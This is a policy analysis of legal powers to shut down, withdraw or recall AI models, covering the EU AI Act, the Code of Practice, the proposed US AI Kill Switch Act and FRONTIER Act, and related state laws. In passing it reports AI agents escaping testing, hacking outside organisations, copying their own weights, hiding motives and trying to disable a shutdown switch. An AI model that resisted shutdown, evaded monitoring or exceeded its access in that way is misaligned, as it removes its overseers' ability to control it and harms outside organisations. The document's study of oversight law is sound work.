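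Under Article 20, a provider with reason to think that its high-risk system does not comply with the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. A provider that can fix the fault may therefore leave the system running. The provider must also tell distributors and, where applicable, deployers. National authorities can intervene if a provider does not act. They can also have a system withdrawn or recalled over persistent paperwork failures, such as missing technical documentation, according to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 83* page.

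The Commission's power over general-purpose models is in Article 93. The text on the European Commission's *Article 93* page allows the Commission, "where necessary and appropriate", to request three kinds of measure from a provider:

- steps to comply with the duties that apply to general-purpose models, such as documentation
- measures to reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about one
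- restricting the model's supply on the market, withdrawing it or recalling it

Only a request for better safeguards depends on an evaluation, so on a literal reading the Commission needs less evidence to recall a model. But the Act's preamble, in a passage reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes withdrawal and recall as ways to enforce a provider's obligations, so a provider could argue that the Commission must first identify a breach. EU law also requires such measures to be proportionate, and a court would probably expect strong evidence before it upheld a recall.

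A provider that ignores a request under Article 93 risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine would be €300 million.

The procedure may be slow. The AI Office can first open a "structured dialogue", in which the provider may offer commitments that the Commission can make binding. Providers also have a right to be heard before the Commission acts, normally with at least ten working days to respond, although the Commission can shorten this in an urgent case. This procedure could work for a model with a known, continuing fault, but if a model is already attacking a water company, most of the damage may happen before the Commission acts.

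SB 1047 required developers to have a way to shut their models down but gave no official an express power to make them use it, whereas Article 93 allows the Commission to request a recall but does not require a provider to prepare for one. The lack of a preparation requirement matters little for a hosted model, which its developer can stop anyway. For an open-weight model, however, the Commission could request a recall that the provider cannot complete.

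### What "recall" can mean for weights

The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems. Withdrawal is any measure "aiming to prevent" a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall is any measure aiming to get a system back from deployers, take it out of service or disable its use. The AI Act does not define either term separately for models, although Article 93 uses both for them.

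The simplest solution is to replace "system" with "model" in the definitions. A court would probably do something like this, since Article 93 would otherwise refer to measures with no defined content. But recall would still cover only models supplied to deployers, and the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so a hobbyist running downloaded weights at home might be outside a recall. A company that has built the model into a product and sells it to others might also be outside it, because the Act calls that company a downstream provider.

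The word "aiming" is more important. On a natural reading, a measure can count as a recall even if thousands of copies keep running. A provider of open weights could therefore comply by making a serious attempt, such as taking down its own download page, asking other sites to do the same, and telling the users it knows about to stop using the model. This makes the duty possible to meet, unlike a duty to shut down every copy.

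The provider may have no legal right to make downloaders comply with a recall. Many open-weight models are released under the Apache 2.0 licence, which is irrevocable for anyone who follows its terms, so a downloader could reply to a recall notice that it still has permission to use the weights. The Commission could not use Article 93 against that downloader either, because the article covers only requests to providers. It does not mention the sites that host downloads or the cloud companies that rent out machines, whereas SB 1047 would have required operators of large clusters to be able to cut off some customers.

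The table applies the two words to models, on the assumption that a court would adapt the definitions in this way.

| Copy | Withdrawal | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted by the developer | The developer stops offering it in the EU | The developer cuts off existing EU customers |
| At a cloud partner | The partner stops offering it, if the developer can insist | The partner cuts off its EU customers, on the same condition |
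| A customer's fine-tuned version that the developer hosts | The developer stops offering new versions | The developer disables it |
| Downloaded weights | The developer removes its own download page and asks other sites to follow | The developer asks users to stop |
| Stolen weights | Probably does not apply, because the developer never supplied the copy | Probably does not apply, for the same reason |
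| An unreleased model in the developer's laboratory | Nothing is on the market to withdraw | No customer has a copy to give up |

Even a fully successful recall of a hosted model would fall short of SB 1047's full shutdown. The measures concern the EU market, so a developer could comply by blocking European customers while the model kept running for everyone else. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can also say it has shut down one model and switched to another. If the new model has the same fault, the Commission would have to start again.

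Neither the Act nor the Commission's public threats of a recall explain how one would work for weights that strangers hold. The EU legislature has come closest in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July. Its preamble discusses a new ban on systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. Providers that keep "effective control" of a system, for example through a website, may have to act on reports of misuse. When people get around a safeguard, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable for the way it released the system, and the preamble gives "open-source releases" as an example. The passage covers one kind of harmful system and does not address the recall of models, but it suggests that the legislature expects less correction from a provider that no longer controls the copies. That would fit a recall duty based on reasonable effort.

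### Models that never reached the market

The escapes from testing in summer 2026 raised doubts about whether the Commission could use Article 93 against an unreleased model. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there was no clear consensus. He described the Act as product legislation, built around concepts such as placing something on the market.

The European Commission told Soares that providers of advanced models must manage systemic risks from the start of the main training run until the model is retired. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they reach the market. The Commission's *General FAQ* partly closes this gap by counting a model as on the market if the company uses it in internal processes essential for providing a service to others. A model that writes code for a company's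 commercial products might count, but one that the company has only tested probably would not.

Even if the Commission is right about the duties, withdrawal and recall are poorly suited to an unreleased model because there is no supply to stop. A request to reduce the risk would fit better, though it could come only after an evaluation. Pandit suggested that regulators clarify which measures they could demand, such as restricting a model's internet access until its developer had fixed the problem. Such a restriction would address an escape from testing more directly than a recall would.

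EU product liability law gives manufacturers a possible defence when they lose control of a product against their will. Gori raised this with Soares and asked whether it should be enough for an AI company whose model is stolen to say that it did not want this to happen, or whether regulators should look at what it did to prevent the theft.

### Stronger powers over a company's own systems

The July amendments gave the AI Office a second set of powers, over AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a chatbot that runs on its developer's model. The AI Office alone now supervises most of these systems, with the powers of a national product-safety authority. In general EU product law, those powers include ordering a company to destroy a product or make it inoperable. If nothing else would remove a serious risk, an authority can also order that online content about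 a product be removed or that access to that content be restricted.

The European Union also allowed the AI Office to impose daily penalties on a company that ignores an order to correct such a system. The limit is 5 percent of average daily turnover, or about €1.4 million a day for a company with €10 billion in annual turnover. A daily penalty gives the company a stronger reason to comply quickly than a single fine for ignoring Article 93.

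These powers are strongest where a shutdown is already easiest, because there the company that made the model usually also runs the system. They do not extend to a startup that builds a product on someone else's downloaded weights. National authorities supervise the startup and can act against its product if it breaks the Act's rules for systems, but that would not affect other products built on the same weights.

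### When open-weight models lose their exemptions

The Act is more lenient towards openly released models unless they are powerful enough to pose a "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm to such things as public health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission explains that a provider of an open model below that level need not keep technical documentation for the authorities, give documentation to companies that build on the model, or appoint a representative in the EU. The provider must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data.

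To qualify for the exemptions, a provider must publish the weights under a licence that lets people use, modify and distribute them, and must not charge for the model. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* notes that a provider loses the exemptions if its licence requires payment for commercial use, and usually also if it collects users' personal data in exchange for access.

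All three exemptions end when a model poses systemic risk. The Act presumes this for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, which is a tenth of SB 1047's threshold, and it sets no minimum training cost. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. A provider can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, but the duties apply until the Commission agrees. Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model with about 3.8×10^25 operations, so the presumption covers it even though its weights have been public since 2024.

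The provider of such a model must evaluate it, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. None of these rules bans an open release, but the duty to reduce risks may discourage one, much as SB 1047's duty of care might have. The recall power adds little to this pressure, because a provider that has already released its weights can do little more than try to recall them.

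### When a modified model gets a new provider

The Commission's *General FAQ* says that a company becomes the provider of a model it has modified if the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. That threshold is about 1.3×10^25 operations for the largest Llama 3.1 model, and 10^26 for a model trained with 3×10^26. So the more computing power went into the original, the more a company can use to modify it without taking on a provider's duties. SB 1047's final text used fixed thresholds instead.

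According to the law firm Freshfields, if a company doesn't know how much computing power the original model used and cannot estimate it, the threshold for models with systemic risk is a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3×10^24. For a model that really took 3×10^26 operations, this is one thirtieth of the threshold that would apply if the company knew the figure, so a company planning a large modification has a good reason to find out.

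Most dangerous modifications would fall far below either figure. Removing a model's safeguards takes very little computing power, so someone who does this and publishes the result would not normally become its provider. The Commission would then have nobody obvious to ask for a recall under Article 93, because the person who made the modified version is not a provider and the original developer does not hold it.

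The Commission has some room to avoid this result. Computing power is only an indicator, and Freshfields describes the underlying test as whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Removing a powerful model's safeguards could plausibly change its systemic risk a great deal. However, the *General FAQ* presents the one-third threshold as the specific case in which a modifier becomes a provider, and people who fine-tune models are likely to rely on that. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which the FAQ explains, are not binding, so the EU's Court of Justice would ultimately decide.

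Under Article 25, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or puts another system to a high-risk use, becomes its provider, regardless of how much computing power it used. It would then have the duty under Article 20 to withdraw or recall the system. The original provider no longer counts as the provider of that version, though it must normally supply documentation and technical help.

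### What signatories to the Code of Practice promised

Providers can voluntarily follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, but Meta refused. In its Safety and Security chapter, which covers models with systemic risk, signatories commit to stop whether or not the Commission requests it.

Signatories must decide in advance what level of systemic risk is acceptable and may proceed with a model only if its risk stays within that level. If the risk is too high, or soon will be, they must hold back the model, restrict its supply, withdraw it or recall it, as necessary. They must then add safeguards and reassess the risk before going ahead. This commitment is closer to SB 1047's safety protocol than to Article 93, because the company sets the limit and makes the first judgment. Unlike SB 1047's protocol, it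 expressly applies to developing and using the model as well as supplying it, so it covers a model that is still in the laboratory.

With open weights, a signatory can be sure of keeping only the promise to hold a model back. The chapter partly accounts for this by requiring safeguards that suit the way the provider releases the model and withstand attempts to remove them, including by fine-tuning. It suggests, as one possible safeguard, giving people access in stages and not publishing the weights at first. A provider could then watch how people misuse the hosted version while it can still switch that version off.

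Signatories must also keep monitoring a model's risks after release, but their duty to protect its weights from theft ends once they publish them. Until then, they must report a serious security breach within five days of learning of it, including when a model copies its own weights to an outside machine. California's SB 53 would require a report of stolen weights only if someone was hurt.

### What applies in December 2026

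The stop-button requirement and the provider's duty to recall a high-risk system do not apply yet. The European Union postponed both in July because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models released since 2 August 2025 | In force since 2 August 2025 |
| The Commission's power to request withdrawal or recall | In force since 2 August 2026 |
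| Duties for general-purpose models released before 2 August 2025 | Providers must comply by 2 August 2027 |
| Articles 14 and 20, for high-risk uses such as hiring | From 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 14 and 20, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |

Some high-risk systems may never need a stop button. If a provider lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same design without meeting the new requirements until it changes the design significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

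The Commission has begun, cautiously, to use its powers over general-purpose models. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). On 24 August the office sent more than 30 providers its first formal requests for information, which covered copyright and transparency as well as safety (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

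On 11 September, a journalist asked the Commission about incidents involving OpenAI's agents. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen thought it was new for the Commission to mention recall publicly in connection with specific incidents. According to Soares, the Commission had also admitted by 21 September that OpenAI had not filed a required report about its agents' contact in May with RubyGems, a software repository.

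Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews report, the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and sent both requests for information. By early December, the Commission had not publicly asked any provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

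## The case for a federal shutdown order: the AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require the largest AI companies to be able to shut down their systems and would let the federal government order them to do so. SB 1047 and the EU rules kept these two measures separate. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026, days after the news that an AI company's model had hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would write the rules and issue the orders, acting through the director of its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

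### Which companies the bill covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers a company only if it meets three conditions. The company must operate an AI system whose development took more than $100 million worth of computing power, or a product that incorporates such a system. It must offer the system to others through "a programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism". It and its affiliates must together have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

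The cost test resembles SB 1047's but has no minimum number of operations. SB 1047 used cloud prices at the start of training, whereas H.R. 9917 refers to the "prevailing" price without fixing a date. If DHS used current prices, a model that cost $150 million to develop would fall below the threshold once the price of computing halved, although it would be just as dangerous.

Under the better reading of the revenue test, a company qualifies through any of its models and must then be able to shut down every one that cost more than $100 million. The duty applies to "a covered technology of such covered entity", and the definition of covered technology contains only the cost test. If each model had to pass the revenue test itself, a model released in March 2027 would not be covered until 2028, since it earned nothing in 2026. Companies replace their best models so often that most customers may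 have moved to a newer one by then.

On that reading, the duty covers models the company has not released. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) gives a narrower reading, in which the covered systems are those offered to third parties, but the bill's text applies that condition to the company rather than to each system.

DHS would have to update both definitions within 90 days of the bill's enactment and every year thereafter. It would consider, among other things, the cost to small businesses, the need to cover work that could advance AI's national security capabilities, and how companies make their weights available. It could not remove the exemption for anyone who operates or supplies a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. A laboratory that gave a model only to academic researchers would therefore need no off switch, however dangerous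 the model was.

### What a company would have to be able to do

DHS would also have 90 days to issue rules on the shutdown capability. A company would have to be able to stop its system from producing answers, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. DHS would have to consider a graduated approach when writing the rules, with milder steps for less serious risks. If a model began probing other companies' servers, for example, its operator might disable its internet access but let it keep answering questions. Other milder steps include slowing a system down and moving services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version.

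The bill does not define "shut down" or mention training, which SB 1047's definition listed separately. DHS would have to decide whether a company must be able to stop a model that is still in training.

The bill does not require anyone to test the switch before an emergency. DHS would have to publish voluntary standards for shutdowns within 180 days, but the mandatory rules are due three months sooner, so companies might have to build their switches before the standards appeared. The bill also forgives a "technical defect" that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering it. If DHS ordered a shutdown and a software fault made the switch fail, the company could argue that it had broken no rule as long as it repaired the switch within that period, even if the model kept running in the meantime. A court might resist that argument in an emergency, but the bill does not exclude emergency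 orders from the exception.

### What permits an order

DHS could issue an order after determining, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut a system down
- a system does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
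- a system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario"

Only the second requires any harm, and the fourth could include trivial events. An AI sales assistant that kept pushing upgrades after its operator told it to stop would arguably be pursuing an unintended goal. The main protection against overreaction is that an order must be proportionate to the incident's nature and immediacy, so DHS could hardly justify shutting the assistant down completely.

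The power is narrow in another respect, because DHS must wait until an incident has happened. It has no ground to order the shutdown of a model that could plan a devastating cyberattack but has never misbehaved. This makes it hard to accept the claim in the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that the bill addresses the problem behind the June 2026 withdrawal of Anthropic's most advanced models. The press release says the Commerce Department acted because of the models' hacking capabilities, but having a capability is not a covered incident.

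The bill also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". This makes sense because testers provoke bad behaviour on purpose, and a company that had to report every instance might test less. But as Broadband Breakfast pointed out, OpenAI said that the Hugging Face breach happened during an internal evaluation, so the exclusion may cover the incident that gave the bill its urgency.

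Lieu could reply that the test ended when the model escaped, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill neither defines nor limits to controlled environments. The drafters could fix this by excluding only behaviour that stays inside the test environment.

Even when an incident clearly qualifies, DHS may learn of it late because the company would have 15 days to report it. California's SB 53 sets the same deadline, but California officials now propose 48 hours.

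### From the order to the appeal

A company that received an order would have to carry it out, preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users and operators as far as practicable, and confirm to DHS that it had complied. DHS would then verify compliance by inspecting the site or examining records, and report to Congress.

Preserving the weights lets investigators find out what went wrong, but the company could later restart the stored model, or someone could steal it.

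The company could appeal, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime. It would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider. DHS would then have five days to decide, and an unanswered request would count as denied. The company could also ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order within 60 days. The bill does not specify how long an order lasts or what the company must do to have it lifted.

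The maximum fine is $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. For a company that barely passes the revenue test, $20 million is about two weeks' revenue from the system. But a company that earns $10 billion a year from its models takes in about $27 million a day, so paying the fine might cost it less than complying. DHS could impose a fine only after giving the company notice and a chance for a hearing. It could also ask the Attorney General to sue, and a judge's order would probably put more pressure on a large company than the fine.

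### Compared with SB 1047

Under SB 1047, developers set their own conditions in advance for shutting a model down. H.R. 9917 gives the government a role in that decision but does not require companies to write conditions. The two approaches would work well together because a company usually notices a problem before DHS does and could act immediately on a condition it had already published.

The two bills also have different triggers. Under SB 1047, a developer could have promised to stop a model that showed a dangerous capability in a test, whereas DHS can order a shutdown only after an incident outside testing. SB 1047 would also have banned using or supplying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even before anyone was hurt, and H.R. 9917 contains no such ban.

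SB 1047 placed its main duty regarding copies on whoever trained the model. Lieu's press release describes H.R. 9917 as also imposing a duty on developers, but the bill's text applies to companies that operate a system and sell access to it, regardless of who trained it.

| Copy | Who had to be able to stop it under SB 1047's final text | Who would have to under H.R. 9917 |
|---|---|---|
| On the developer's own or rented machines | The developer | The developer, if it passes the three tests |
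| At a cloud partner under contract | The developer, if it controlled the copy | The partner, if it passes the tests itself |
| A customer's fine-tuned version that the developer hosts | Probably the developer | Probably the developer, if it passes the tests |
| Downloaded open weights | Nobody, except a cluster operator in cases of very heavy use | Whoever runs the copy, if it passes the tests |
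| Stolen or escaped weights | The same as for downloaded weights | In practice, nobody |

The Act fills a gap in SB 1047. A cloud company that earns $600 million a year from selling access to another company's model must be able to stop that service, even if the developer has no control over it. This applies whether the cloud company obtained the weights by contract or downloaded them. But very few companies earn that much from one system, so most people running downloaded weights would have no such duty.

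A company that only publishes weights is almost certainly outside the bill. It may run the model itself, but a download page is not much like an interface or a hosted service, where the weights stay with the company. Free downloads also bring in no revenue. The non-commercial exemption usually does not apply, because most open licences allow commercial use.

DHS could try to include such companies when it updates the definitions, since it must consider how they make weights available. The bill doesn't say whether open release should count for or against coverage. Including them would mean requiring a shutdown ability that they lose when they release the weights, which would revive the 2024 argument about a de facto ban. A court might also doubt that a power to "update" a definition allows DHS to abandon most of it.

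In *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), however, Lieu said that the bill would not affect open-weight models as written, though it might later bring them into an alert system. He called them a difficult problem because people can change them however they like after downloading them.

His answer is less secure for a company that sells hosted access to a model and also publishes its weights. That company passes the tests, so it must be able to "shut down such technology". The bill mentions neither copies nor control, so an opponent could argue that the duty includes every download, much as a16z argued about SB 1047. Two of the other three required capabilities concern users' access and accounts, which suggests the drafters were thinking of the company's own service. Adding "controlled by a developer", the phrase that settled the matter in California,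 would settle it here too.

### Why supporters want the government to decide

Lieu argues that AI is moving from answering questions to taking actions, such as making financial transactions and controlling transport systems, and that the government needs clear authority to stop a system that goes wrong. In the press release, Mark Beall of The AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, argued that cars can go fast because they have brakes, and that developers who can stop their agents will win customers their competitors can't. If he is right, though, companies have a good commercial reason to build the switches without a law.

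The case for a government order is stronger when a company has a shutdown switch but does not want to use it. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligent AI, said the government must have the power to shut AIs down when they threaten national security. An order would also end a cautious company's worry about losing customers to a bolder one, provided DHS treats both alike.

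Officials already have some power to stop models, and supporters can argue that a statute would make their use of it more predictable. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises an essay by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, who argued that the June order against Anthropic showed that the federal government has enormous power but no coherent legal framework for using it. H.R. 9917 would set out grounds for an order and a way to appeal it. But it would not stop officials from using export law again, so they could still avoid the new procedure.

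### Who decides, what the switch stops, and when

Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that kill-switch proposals leave it dangerously unclear who would activate the switch, what it would shut off and when a shutdown would be justified.

H.R. 9917 gives the shutdown decision to the Secretary of Homeland Security but places few checks on that power. The Secretary must consult two other officials but doesn't need either to agree, and the bill doesn't require the company to be given written reasons before the order takes effect. Together with the broad definition of loss of control and the lack of an end date, these weak checks would make it easier for a Secretary to use an order to punish a company. The company could go to court, but its product might be offline for weeks before a ruling.

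The objection is stronger when it concerns what the switch would stop. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) explains that there are many possible switches, from blocking one network address to disconnecting a data centre, and that the person able to operate the right one may not be the model's developer. A company can cut off a customer who misuses its hosted model, but stopping an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several companies to act together. H.R. 9917 lets DHS give orders only to the covered entity "at issue", so an order would usually not cover a cloud company whose machines an escaped agent had rented.

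A model might also resist being shut down. Semafor reported that models have already been caught trying to copy themselves elsewhere, hide their motives and disable a switch. Under H.R. 9917, a model's hiding from a monitoring mechanism or interfering with a shutdown instruction would itself justify an order. An order helps only if the company can still stop the model another way, such as by turning off the machines.

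Bambauer and Nguyen argue in their Washington Examiner op-ed, *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), that a switch could cause the disaster it is meant to prevent. This is at least possible where hospitals or utilities depend on a model. DHS would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it wrote its rules, but the bill does not repeat that requirement for an emergency order. Proportionality would probably lead a careful Secretary to consider the risk anyway, but it would be safer to require this expressly, and to require companies to know which essential services rely on them.

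Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that the debate has focused too much on who should decide on a shutdown and too little on how to carry it out. They studied the last resort of cutting off a data centre's electricity and concluded that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do it quickly. In two recent events, backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. If a company refused to act, Colgan and colleagues expected that the realistic option would be to go to court. H.R. 9917 has the same limitation, because it gives DHS no power to enter a data centre and turn off the machines itself.

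### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have a competing bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the model took more than 10^26 operations to train and the Secretary finds an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

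The threshold of harm is much higher than in H.R. 9917, but the Secretary can act before any incident occurs. The order can also stop an unreleased model, and the bill does not exclude risks that appear during testing. A breach like the one at Hugging Face could therefore support an order if it revealed a risk that met the threshold. An independent organisation that assesses the largest developers would have to refer an imminent risk to the Secretary within 72 hours, so the government would not depend entirely on the developers' own reports.

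Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could issue a provisional order of up to 45 days based on a preliminary finding. A final order would require written reasons and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a fresh finding. The developer could ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one was issued, except on constitutional grounds, whereas a company under H.R. 9917 could go to court immediately. The maximum fine would be $10 million per violation per day, and anyone who wilfully violated an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

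The act covers copies in more detail than H.R. 9917 does. Its definition of releasing a model includes making it available for copying, so an order could stop a developer from publishing weights. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an order also applies to modified versions and to later models trained largely on the original's outputs.

A shutdown order under the act binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows of the order and acts together with them, so its power over downloaded copies is limited. Someone with no ties to the developer who fine-tuned the weights is not acting together with the developer merely by continuing to run them. It is less clear whether an order would bind a website that kept distributing the developer's weights after learning of the order.

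The FRONTIER Act would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This answers Rozenshtein's complaint better than H.R. 9917 does, though an official could still try to justify an export order on other grounds. But the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists no duty to maintain an off switch, so a developer might receive an order that it had never prepared to carry out.

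### Blocking a model before release

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a different approach. Their draft would require developers to design products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. By mid-September, the senators had not published a text and were still discussing how much power to give the government and who should test the models.

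A power to block release, like the ban that New York dropped from its RAISE Act, would apply before any outside copies existed. But the government would have to judge a model's danger before any incident had occurred, and a mistaken refusal would keep a useful model from everybody. The power also would not help with a model that escaped or caused damage inside the company before release.

### What would happen to state laws

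H.R. 9917 does not override state AI laws, except that it exempts companies' reports from disclosure under state public-records laws. California could still require its own shutdown protocols and issue its own orders.

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for catastrophic risk disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting. Trahan's office says the provision targets laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office presents a uniform standard as a way to prevent a patchwork of state rules.

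California's November 2026 proposals would only partly survive. Shutdown is not one of the three areas, so the state could probably still give itself power to order one. But a 48-hour reporting deadline would be a rule on incident reporting, and independent checks of a company's shutdown protocol would look like outside auditing. California might end up with the power to stop a model but less information about when to use it. The provision could also conflict with California's SB 813, which, according to the privacy association IAPP, sets up independent organisations to assess new frontier models but does not require a kill switch.

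An earlier draft from June would have overridden state rules for three years, Roll Call (2026) reported. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called that draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its sweeping override of state law made it harmful on balance. The July bill narrowed the override, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says this won over Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group.

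Trahan followed up on 19 November with an outline that would keep state laws more protective than the federal rules and override weaker ones. No bill text had followed by the end of the month. The Senate draft would also override state AI laws. Lieu accepts that federal rules could displace state ones if Congress set a reasonable standard, but he would reject a bill that prevented states from going further.

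### Where the bills stand in December 2026

Congress has passed none of these bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of those 11 had reached the House floor. At the end of November, H.R. 9917 was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the session's last weeks and told Bloomberg Government that this "can be done in a lame duck session".

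If that fails, the bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, and Lieu will have to reintroduce it. He would then be in a stronger position, because House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus on 18 November and will control the chamber from January. He is also drafting a separate bill on AI testing, auditing and disclosure.

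## Whether a duty limited to the developer's own copies achieves its purpose

SB 1047's final text would have required developers to be able to stop only their own copies of a model, and most later proposals have much the same limit. In 2024, people could only guess whether that would be enough. Since then, two companies have had to stop powerful models at short notice, and American businesses have built products on Chinese models that their developers cannot switch off.

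### The argument about the exemption

Mowshowitz supported the bill but made the case against the limit in June 2024. He argued that excusing developers from stopping other people's copies meant nobody could shut down an open-weight model, which was the danger the duty addressed. Developers of open models had complained that they could not meet the requirement and had received an exception, but he saw that inability as the reason to worry about their models.

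Mowshowitz also objected to a change in which models the bill covered. Before 5 June, the definition included any model likely to perform about as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, whatever it cost. The amendments removed that test and added the $100 million minimum cost. He pointed out that computing was getting cheaper and training methods more efficient, so the models outside the law would keep getting stronger. Their developers would have no shutdown duty, even for the copies they ran themselves.

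Defenders of the limit can reply that a law should not require the impossible. They can also argue that the most capable models are hosted, so a duty on developers covers the copies most likely to cause a catastrophe.

The impossibility argument is weaker than it sounds, because a developer can choose not to publish the weights. A duty covering every copy would amount to the ban on open release that critics feared in 2024, but a legislature could decide that the danger justified a ban. That decision depends largely on whether hosted models are in fact the ones that matter most.

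### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They were the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that at 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June, the US government ordered the company to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* cites a source who told Fortune that the company had 90 minutes to pull its newest model.

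Customers lost access quickly. GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 throughout its coding assistant the same day. Amazon Web Services (AWS), one of Anthropic's cloud partners, posted a notice at 9:26 pm, about four hours after the order arrived, according to the copy in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). AWS did not say exactly when its customers lost the model, so four hours is only a rough estimate of how long they kept access after the order.

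CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order did not require a general shutdown. Anthropic cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time (Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026)). An official who orders a partial shutdown may get a complete one if the company has not built a way to separate one group of users from another. The AI Kill Switch Act's requirement that companies be able to suspend particular accounts would help only if they knew which accounts to suspend.

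Copies at cloud partners were one of the unclear cases under SB 1047. In June, Anthropic asked AWS to revoke access for all users in all regions, and AWS complied. That is encouraging, but this was an easy test because a government order backed Anthropic's request, and Amazon's own researchers had found the weakness in Fable 5 that led to it. A partner might respond more slowly if a developer acted on its own suspicions and the partner stood to lose a popular product.

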